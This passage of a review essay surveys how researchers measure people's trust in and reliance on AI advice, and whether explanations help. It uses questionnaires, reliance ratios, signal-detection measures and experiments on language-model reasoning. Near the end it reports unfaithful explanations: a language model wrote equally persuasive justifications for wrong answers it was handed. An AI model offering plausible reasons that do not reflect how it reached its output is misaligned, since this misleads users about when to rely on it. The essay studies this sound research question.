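People scored the incompetent assistant 0.8 points higher on the full scale. One likely reason is that an assistant can choose badly without being deceptive or underhanded, so people disagreed with those descriptions, and reverse scoring counted their disagreement as trust. The gap was smaller for the assistant that hid its sponsors, as this explanation would predict, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Good assistants also scored lower on the full scale, so it made good and bad systems look more alike.

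The short scale has no statement about honesty, yet scores on it fell when the assistant favoured its sponsors. This drop doesn't prove that the scale detects doubts about honesty. The user in that story also paid more than necessary, so people may have lowered their ratings because the recommendation was poor.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modify the questionnaires they use in more than half of publications, for example by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence", and rarely check the new version. Replacing one noun may be harmless, but dropping the negative statements changes what the average measures.

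### A high score and a good machine

If explanations raise doctors' trust in a dosing program from 5.0 to 5.8 out of 7, the scores alone can't show whether the explanations corrected undertrust or worsened overtrust.

For this reason, Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their review any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but did not consider how good the system was. Only two medical studies remained. Many of the others had tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do.

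Most of the studies they kept compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. Suppose one dosing program is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and doctors rate their trust in each from 0 to 100:

| | Trust in the better program | Trust in the worse program |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 70 | 65 |
| Explanation A | 80 | 75 |
| Explanation B | 80 | 50 |

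Explanation A raised trust in both programs equally, so doctors could distinguish them no better than before. Explanation B widened the gap between the ratings from 5 points to 30. Merritt and colleagues call how much trust changes with reliability "trust sensitivity", which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. Explanation B raises it from 5/30 ≈ 0.17 to 30/30 = 1. Doctors who rated the programs at 40 and 10 would also have a sensitivity of 1, but they might be undertrusting both. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a difference in the right direction does not show that either rating is at the right level.

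To check the level of trust against the machine's record, researchers need an answer in the same units. They could ask doctors how many of the program's next 100 recommendations they expect to be right, then compare the answer with the number that are right. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots gave a similar estimate for their icing aid. Such an estimate measures a belief about accuracy, but trust also depends on other things, so researchers should ask about trust as well.

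A question about overall trust also combines a program's strengths and weaknesses. A doctor might rate their trust at 7 for the program's arithmetic, 6 for its kidney adjustments and 2 for patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. The average is 5, the same as for a colleague who rates all three at 5. If the program is good at the first two and bad at the third, only the first doctor's trust is well calibrated. Scharowski and colleagues argue that high trust and high distrust can coexist, using the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. But separate questions about poems and references would capture the same attitudes on a single scale from distrust to trust.

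Researchers can also measure trust separately for each situation. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people marked their trust on a line after every trial of the memory task. For calibration, it would be better to ask before people learn whether the advice was right, because afterwards they may just be rating the result. Other scales measure trust in a particular situation. When Scharowski and colleagues used them, the scores correlated at 0.85 with trust on the Jian scale. People had seen only one short video of each system, so this correlation doesn't show that the situational questions are redundant.

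More specific questions solve only part of the problem. McGrath and colleagues warn that a 12-item questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI system and may change how they work. Someone who has to rate their trust in every recommendation may start examining the recommendations more closely. They may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or misjudge their own attitude, and more questions of the same kind won't reveal either problem.

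### Choosing a scale to test an explanation

For most experiments on explanations, the three-statement scale is the best choice. It is short enough to repeat, distinguished good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full Jian scale, and doesn't count a belief that the program is honest as evidence that it is competent. Its main weakness is that it is narrow. Researchers have also tested it only on systems that were plainly good or plainly bad, so nobody knows whether it would distinguish a program that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

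A researcher testing the dosing program's explanations could give doctors a good and a bad version of the program, each with and without explanations. The doctors would complete the short scale for each kind of case, with only the name of the program and the task changed in the wording. They would also estimate how many of 100 similar recommendations would be right. Before learning whether an individual recommendation was correct, they could mark their trust in it on a line, as Muir and Moray's operators did for the pump.

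Körber's statements about understanding the system would be useful to add, because an explanation might raise trust without helping anyone understand the program. His statements about developers are worth including if doctors might suspect that the hospital or the manufacturer has other motives. The full Jian scale makes sense mainly when the researcher is interested in suspicion or fear of harm, and then trust and distrust should have separate scores. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* describes a newer scale for chatbot users. It covers areas such as emotional validation and a sense of bond with the system, so a warmer tone might raise the scores without making the program's doses more accurate.

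## Measuring appropriate reliance from behaviour

A doctor can rate a dosing program highly on a trust questionnaire and still overrule most of its recommendations. Researchers therefore record people's decisions and infer calibration by comparing how often people follow the advice with how often it is right. Mehrotra and colleagues sorted definitions of appropriate trust by whether they concern people's beliefs, intentions or actions, and decisions are evidence only about actions.

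*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance on AI and found no agreed way to measure it. Ten experiments measured whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten also took account of what people thought before seeing the advice. The other two tested whether the AI dominated people's decisions, for better or worse.

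### Counting agreement and mistakes

Suppose that doctors decide whether each of 100 prescriptions is safe, and a program gives them its own verdict, which is right for 80 of them. The doctors work first without explanations and later, on similar prescriptions, with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
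| Agreement rate | 78% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 15% | 5% |

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Because there are only two answers, a doctor who rejects wrong advice is always right. Without explanations, the doctors are therefore right on 68 + 10 = 78 prescriptions.

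The doctors are worse at telling right advice from wrong when they have the explanations, even though agreement and accuracy both rise, which suggests that the explanations helped. Without explanations, they followed 85 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice, a gap of 35 points. With them, they follow 95 and 80 per cent, a gap of 15 points. They now accept nearly all the advice and still do no better than the program would alone.

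An agreement rate close to the program's accuracy can also be misleading. Without explanations, the agreement rate is 78 per cent and the program's accuracy is 80 per cent, which looks like excellent calibration. But a doctor who followed the program on 80 out of 100 prescriptions, picked at random, would have an agreement rate equal to the program's accuracy and be right on only about 68 prescriptions (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20).

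Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Measuring overreliance alone is risky, because a designer could reduce it to zero by persuading people to ignore the program.

### Answering before and after the advice

These counts don't show whether the program changed anyone's mind. A doctor who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore had people answer, see the advice and answer again, a design they took from research on human advisers. They leave out cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because an unchanged answer could then reflect reliance on the AI or on oneself.

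Suppose the doctors' first answers are right for 60 of the 80 prescriptions that the program gets right, and for 12 of the 20 that it gets wrong. They then disagree with the program about 32 prescriptions. If they never abandon an answer that the program shares, the disagreements end like this:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
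| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 8 |

Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios from these outcomes:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

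The explanations raise the doctors' RAIR from 8/20 = 40 per cent to 80 per cent, but their RSR falls from 10/12 ≈ 83 per cent to 33 per cent. Researchers need both ratios because the two can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples were associated with higher RAIR and lower RSR. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the reverse for explanations shown with confidence scores.

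The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the advised answer. It rises from about 31 per cent (10/32) to 75 per cent (24/32). Like the agreement rate, it does not distinguish right advice from wrong.

Measured overreliance can vary widely depending on which cases researchers divide by. Without explanations, the doctors followed 10 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 50 per cent. But they had already made eight of those mistakes before seeing the advice, so the program misled them in only two of the 12 cases where it could have, or 17 per cent. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those two cases by all 32 initial disagreements, which yields 6 per cent.

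Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for the person and the AI together to beat the AI alone:

RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*

Here *IA* is the number of cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and *CA* is the number where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. The left side counts the AI errors that people corrected, and the right side counts the good advice they rejected. Without explanations, the doctors corrected 10 errors and rejected 12 pieces of good advice, so they scored two points below the program. With explanations, both numbers were 4, and the doctors matched the program's score. For the doctors to also do better than they did alone, their switches from wrong to right answers must outnumber their switches from right to wrong. This was true both without explanations (8 against 2) and with them (16 against 8).

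Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive similar conditions for decisions in general and also cover cases where the person and the AI initially agree. They warn, based on seven clinical case studies, of a "dominance trap", in which a much more accurate AI leads people to stop correcting it. The invented doctors are moving towards this trap, since their corrections fall from 10 to 4.

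Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. Explanations that highlighted influential words raised RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent, while RSR hardly changed, going from 72 to 69 per cent. The researchers took the high RSR without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This seems mistaken, because participants were almost equally reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. Without explanations, they gave way to right advice in 30 per cent of cases and to wrong advice in 28 per cent.

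With explanations, people deferred to right advice in 39 per cent of cases and to wrong advice in 31 per cent. The gap is wider than it was without explanations, but each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Separating judgement from willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives separate measures of whether people can tell good advice from bad and how willing they are to follow advice at all. Following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm:

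*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 0.5 at zero. A *d′* of zero means people can't distinguish right advice from wrong. A positive *c* means they tend to reject advice, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it.

When the doctors disagree with the program, explanations raise their hit rate from 0.40 to 0.80 and their false-alarm rate from 0.17 to 0.67. Their *c* moves from 0.61 to −0.64, and their *d′* falls from 0.71 to 0.41. The doctors go from reluctant to eager to take the program's advice, and they become worse at judging which advice to take. If only *c* had moved, a designer could have tried to make them more cautious again. Because *d′* also fell, the explanations need to give different information.

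Both measures are unreliable when people see few cases. Someone who never follows wrong advice has a false-alarm rate of zero, and *z* of zero is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds a half to the count and one to the number of opportunities. No false alarms in four cases then becomes 0.5/5 = 0.1. Four cases is realistic, because each person in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment received wrong advice on eight reviews and would have been right at first on only about half of them.

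Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they accepted its advice 34 per cent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they were too reluctant to change their answers. The AI contradicted people and was right in about 21 per cent of all cases, and contradicted them and was wrong in 13 per cent. If people had always accepted its advice, they would have been right in roughly 62 per cent of these disagreements, but these figures imply that they were right in about 52 per cent. Overreliance, which researchers measure more often, was a smaller problem in these datasets than underreliance.

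### A benchmark for what people could have done

None of these measures shows how well anyone could have done with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice, and then chooses between the two answers. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI, and the appropriate level as the rational decision-maker's reliance level.

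Suppose that eight of the doctors' 32 disagreements with the program concern patients with unusual combinations of illnesses, and the doctors are right about all eight. The program is right in 20 of the other 24. A rational decision-maker would side with the doctors on the unusual patients and with the program on the rest. The benchmark also includes the 60 prescriptions that both got right from the start, so it is 60 + 8 + 20 = 88 right answers. The baseline is 80, the score from always using the better of the two alone. The appropriate reliance level is 24/32, or 75 per cent.

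Without explanations, the doctors' reliance level was only 31 per cent, or ten disagreements. A rational decision-maker limited to following the program ten times would do so only for ordinary patients, and would expect a total of

60 + 8 + 10 × 20/24 + 14 × 4/24 ≈ 78.7

This intermediate score splits the doctors' shortfall in two:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 88 | 88 |
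| Best possible at the doctors' reliance level | 78.7 | 88 |
| Doctors' actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 9.3 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.7 | 8 |

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the program too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the distance between baseline and benchmark, 8 points here, to allow comparisons between experiments. With explanations, the doctors follow the program in exactly the right number of disagreements but choose the wrong ones, so they lose all the improvement they could have made on the program's performance.

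Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI. Explanations of the advice hadn't improved people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

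The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In an earlier study of hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the rational decision-maker scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. People could add almost nothing to the AI's performance, so even a perfect explanation would have been unlikely to help a team beat the AI.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each review appears only once in the data, an ideal decision-maker who treats the data as the true distribution of cases knows every answer, which makes real people's discrimination loss look too large. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark for their main results, and report that their conclusions held under a stricter one that groups similar cases.

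### When a good adviser turns bad

Muir was interested in how operators respond when a machine changes, but most experiments keep the AI's quality constant and average over cases. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes measuring how much of their own performance people keep when advice becomes unreliable. In its simpler form, the method compares people's accuracy before and after they see wrong advice. The doctors' first answers were right for 12 of the 20 prescriptions that the program got wrong (60 per cent). Seeing the advice reduced this to 50 per cent without explanations and 20 per cent with them.

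The other form follows people over time. It divides their performance in each period after the AI gets worse by their performance beforehand, and averages the shortfalls:

resilience = 1 − average of (1 − performance / earlier performance)

If people do better in a period than they did before, their shortfall for that period is zero. Suppose a doctor scored 80 before the program deteriorated, and then 60, 70 and 80 in the next three periods. The shortfalls are 0.25, 0.125 and 0, so resilience is 0.875. A doctor who dropped to 60 and stayed there would have a resilience of 0.75, though the lowest score was 60 in both cases. In data from chess players whose AI adviser suddenly got worse, performance fell sharply and then partly recovered.

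People can score well on this measure by ignoring all advice. Liu found that people who were less misled by wrong advice when judging art tended to do worse when the advice was right. Liu therefore recommends also reporting how much people gain from good advice. The score also depends on how quickly people notice the change, which makes it a closer test of Muir's concern than a single overreliance rate.

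### What decisions leave out

All these measures use people's decisions, which depend on self-confidence, effort and habit as well as trust. One doctor may accept the program's verdicts at the end of a long shift because checking them is hard work, and another may have clicked "accept" so often that they no longer think about it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) makes the general point that acceptance rates show whether people take advice but not how they reach that decision.

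High stakes can make sensible caution look like low trust, as with the choice of heavy armour in the simulated building searches, and they can distort RAIR in the same way. Suppose the program calls a prescription safe and the doctor doubts it, and approving a dangerous dose would do six times as much harm as delaying a safe one. The doctor should then approve it only if the chance that the program is right exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If the program is right in 20 out of 24 such disagreements, or 83 per cent, the doctor should never defer to it. Their RAIR for these prescriptions would then be zero, the worst possible score, even though they had judged the program's reliability correctly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* takes the stakes into account by defining overreliance as a standard of checking that is too lenient for them.

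People can also follow the same advice for different reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations to decide reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. Someone who checked the evidence and someone who found the explanation convincing could behave identically until the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

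The two-step design also changes the behaviour it records. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may make people think harder about the case or cling to their first answer, which could explain why so few of their participants switched. Doctors who see a program's advice as soon as they open a file might follow it far more often. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 they reviewed, so there is little evidence about how large this difference is.

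In the same hotel-review experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept right advice, but the average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. A researcher who saw only people's decisions might have concluded that explanations increased trust. People who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its right advice and slightly less likely to resist its wrong advice. In signal-detection terms, higher trust was associated with a greater willingness to follow advice, with no sign of better judgement about which advice to follow.

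## Experiments on explanations of AI advice

Many researchers, including Schemmer and colleagues, who used hotel reviews, have added explanations to AI advice. They often find that trust, reliance and accuracy don't change together.

Some explanations list the features of a case that most influenced the output. Others show similar past cases, or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Language models usually write a paragraph of reasons. In Muir's terms, any of these might help people predict when a system will be right, or might only raise their faith in it.

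### From confidence scores to thinking first

In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Showing how confident the AI was in each prediction helped people follow it when it was more likely to be right, but showing how much each feature had contributed to the prediction did not. Neither made the final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people might have had too little knowledge beyond the AI's to do much better when they rejected its advice.

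A year later, Bansal and colleagues published the law school admission experiment that Guo and colleagues would reanalyse, along with experiments in which people judged reviews. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but explanations only made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, described experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at guessing what it would predict. But they were no better at judging when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to look at. This shows a gap in Muir's idea of predictability when researchers apply it to AI advice. A dairy operator knows how fast the pump should run, so predicting its behaviour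 is nearly the same as predicting its errors. Someone who asks an AI system for a price doesn't know the right answer, and may be able to predict the system's estimate without knowing whether it will be accurate.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think before relying on an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. These obstacles, which the researchers called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. They also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a hospital that let doctors choose their favourite version of a dosing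 program might reject the safest one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice much easier to check, for instance in a maze that was hard to solve alone. They didn't help when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze.

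### Explanations and rated trust

Whether explanations seem to raise trust depends a good deal on how researchers study it. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) is a database of findings from research papers. It has 103 findings on transparency and trust from uncontrolled studies, and 94 of them showed an increase in trust. Of its 14 findings from controlled experiments, eight showed an increase and six showed no effect. Several findings can come from one paper, so these counts don't measure how often explanations work. But uncontrolled studies would produce this pattern if people who already trusted a system also tended to describe it as transparent.

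Other reviews also report mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explanations, with an average of 285 participants. Heatmaps that showed where an AI was looking raised trust in some complex visual tasks, but showing several kinds of explanation at once took more mental effort and did not always raise trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could reduce it. Baltes and colleagues point out that trust ought to fall when an explanation reveals an error, so a drop in trust may mean the explanation worked.

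Explanations can greatly increase trust in an AI system. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people judged 15 loan applications with each AI system they used. Their average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. The explanations influenced novices the most. Experts' trust was well calibrated for both the good system and the worse one, which suggests that novices responded to having an explanation, while experts responded to its content.

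*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports how people's trust in a program changed after they received explanations of it. The program searches for good settings by trying promising ones, and people filled in Körber's trust scale before and after the explanations. Among those whose explanations took the form of rules, the total score rose from 56.4 to 59.9 out of 95. Rated reliability rose from 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5, but the average rating of how well they could understand and predict the program was 3.2 both times. Their general tendency to trust automation also rose, from 2.7 to 2.9. Explaining one program should hardly change that tendency, so some of them may just have answered more favourably the second time.

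In other experiments, people do feel they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 128 people looked at charts about an AI's output, with and without a language model's explanation. Rated trust rose by about 0.255 with the explanations, and 0.239 of this came through people feeling that they understood better. But people rated their own understanding, and someone can feel that they understand a system and still be unable to tell when it will fail. A generally good impression of the explanation could also have raised both ratings.

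Explanations improve calibration if they make trust follow a system's reliability more closely. An experiment in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested this with four explanation formats, including a decision tree and highlighted text, and two versions of an AI diagnostic aid, one more reliable than the other. Participants trusted the more reliable version more, and they trusted some formats more than others. But no format reliably widened the gap in trust between the two versions, and format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. The study had only 22 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

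How much people say they trust an AI is also a poor guide to what they do. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people explored data with suggestions from an AI. Making the AI more transparent did not significantly change trust. People took more suggestions in the harder of two tasks, although the suggestions there were less accurate. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one, an AI system began making errors, and people's trust in it fell more than their reliance on it.

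### How much explanations add to accuracy

The best estimate of what explanations do for accuracy comes from Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies. They all involved choices that people could get right or wrong. Haag measured effects with Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. People who received AI advice with an explanation did considerably better than people with no help at all (*g* = 0.52). But this combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. When the comparison was with people who received advice and no explanation, the effect almost disappeared:

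| Studies included | Effect of adding an explanation (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 per cent of the time. Haag couldn't distinguish the effect from zero among the studies with a low risk of bias. The type of explanation made no reliable difference, whether it listed important features, showed examples or described what would have changed the decision.

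There is little sign that the near-zero average hides large benefits in some settings and harm in others. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared. The meta-analysis leaves out studies that asked people to predict an AI's output, because they don't measure performance on the task. It therefore can't show whether explanations make systems more predictable, only that they don't improve people's accuracy much.

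*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of work with AI, found that AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). But this compares different experiments, and researchers who add explanations may also use better AI systems or easier tasks, so Haag's comparison of explained with unexplained advice is a fairer test. In *AutoAnalysis*, the strongest predictor of whether AI help improved people's performance was whether the AI or the people did better alone.

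Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments on how explanations and other interventions affect appropriate reliance. Seven of the experiments found an improvement, five found that reliance became less appropriate, and six found no explicit effect.

One large experiment did find that explanations helped. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 people without medical training judged whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. They worked alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved their performance and made them more likely to correct a mistaken first impression, even when the AI was making the same mistake. A good explanation should have this effect, because a person who sees weak reasons for a conclusion they share has grounds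 to doubt both the AI and themselves.

In the same experiment, explanations helped more when the AI was confident and when people weren't confident in themselves. That is sensible if the AI's confidence is accurate, but a confident AI would have the same advantage when it was wrong.

### Reasons and links from a language model

Language models give reasons without anyone asking for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants could see an answer from an invented language model called Theta, which was right half the time. It came alone, with a paragraph of reasons, with three links to sources, or with both. They also rated how well each response justified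 its answer, from 1 to 7:

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, but Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between these increases. People thought the explanations justified wrong answers as well as right ones. With the answer alone, 71 per cent of people wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was right and 65 per cent when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28 per cent.

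The 82.8 per cent overstates how often Theta misled people, because most people got these questions wrong anyway. That also explains why people given only the answer agreed with it more when it was wrong.

Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37 per cent of the time if they clicked and 24 per cent if they didn't. This difference may be partly because careful people click more. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which people can't count on outside an experiment.

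It might seem to follow that a chatbot should give links and leave out the reasons, but that depends on how often it is right. If a model is right on a share *p* of such questions, the figures in the table imply that people do better with both than with links alone when

79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*) > 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above about 0.57. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, people would score about 74 per cent with both and 69 per cent with links alone, assuming they reacted to each answer as they did in the experiment. Adding explanations would raise accuracy simply because people accepted more of a good model's answers. They would also still do far worse than if they had accepted everything.

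Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it didn't. The difference is some evidence that people read the explanations, but the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

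### Mistakes in displayed reasoning

Many language models now show the steps leading to their answer, which looks like the view of the machine's workings that Muir recommended. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a step is faulty. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short description of a moral situation, along with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction, or adding an invented detail.

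Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements, both from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

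People were much worse at noticing missing steps than contradictions. Their sensitivity (*d′*), which accounts for errors they reported in sound reasoning, was about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust reflects whether they agree with the verdict more than whether the reasoning is sound. Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. But trust also followed the quality of the reasoning when people could see what was wrong. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. This fits Muir's theory fairly well, since operators trusted the pump less when they noticed any sign of incompetence. People's weakness was in noticing errors,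 and the experiment may even understate this weakness, because a question about errors prompts people to look for one. The question may also have exaggerated the drop in trust, since people who had just reported an error might have felt obliged to give a low rating.

Finding a faulty step in the reasoning is different from finding a wrong answer. Park and colleagues varied the verdict separately from the reasoning, so sound reasoning could accompany a verdict that contradicted the benchmark's label. For moral questions, the label itself is debatable, and someone could reasonably agree with a verdict but reject the argument for it.

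The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. People reported errors in 50 per cent of cases when it used words like "might" and "perhaps", and in 41 per cent when it used words like "definitely". Trust and agreement hardly changed. People reported errors about 58 per cent of the time when the reasoning was flawed, so these lower percentages must include intact reasoning too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. But the difference was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also kept people from noticing some real errors.

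Park and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so readers could not use it to judge whether the system was right, as people could with the confidence figures that Spain and Bliss displayed beside radar images. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with language models, some kinds of statements about uncertainty helped people rely on the models appropriately and others did not.

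Using another AI to check the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found between 30 and 68 per cent of the missing steps, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. When the researchers asked specifically about missing steps, detection rose to 90 per cent, but the models also rejected half of the sound reasoning.

### When an explanation hides the machine

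An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its output. The reasons a language model gives need not be faithful. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer was correct and asked it why, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. Its reasons can't have led to the answer, because it was given the answer first. It wrote a fluent paragraph each time, and readers rated the two kinds of paragraph equally.

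If the display on the dairy's pump always showed the rate the operator had set, whatever the pump was doing, it would look right through every fault, and the operator could watch it for a month without learning when the pump was likely to drift. An explanation that would be just as convincing if the system had gone wrong is no better than that display. Muir linked seeing a machine at work to being able to predict it, and such an explanation breaks that link. It can still raise people's faith in the machine by making them feel they have seen it at work.

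Suppose a dosing program is right for 80 patients out of 100 and writes a convincing explanation for 95 per cent of its right doses and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. Of the 94 doses with convincing explanations, 76 are right, or 81 per cent, which is barely more than the 80 per cent the doctor could expect without reading the explanations. Four of the six doses with unconvincing explanations are also right, so a doctor with no better information should accept those too.

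Now suppose the explanations come from the program's real calculation, and half of its mistakes are visible in them. Convincing explanations accompany 76 right doses and 10 wrong ones, so the doctor can be 88 per cent sure of a dose that comes with one. Unconvincing explanations accompany 4 right doses and 10 wrong ones, so the doctor should usually overrule those doses. The program is no more accurate than before, but the doctor can now predict some of its failures.

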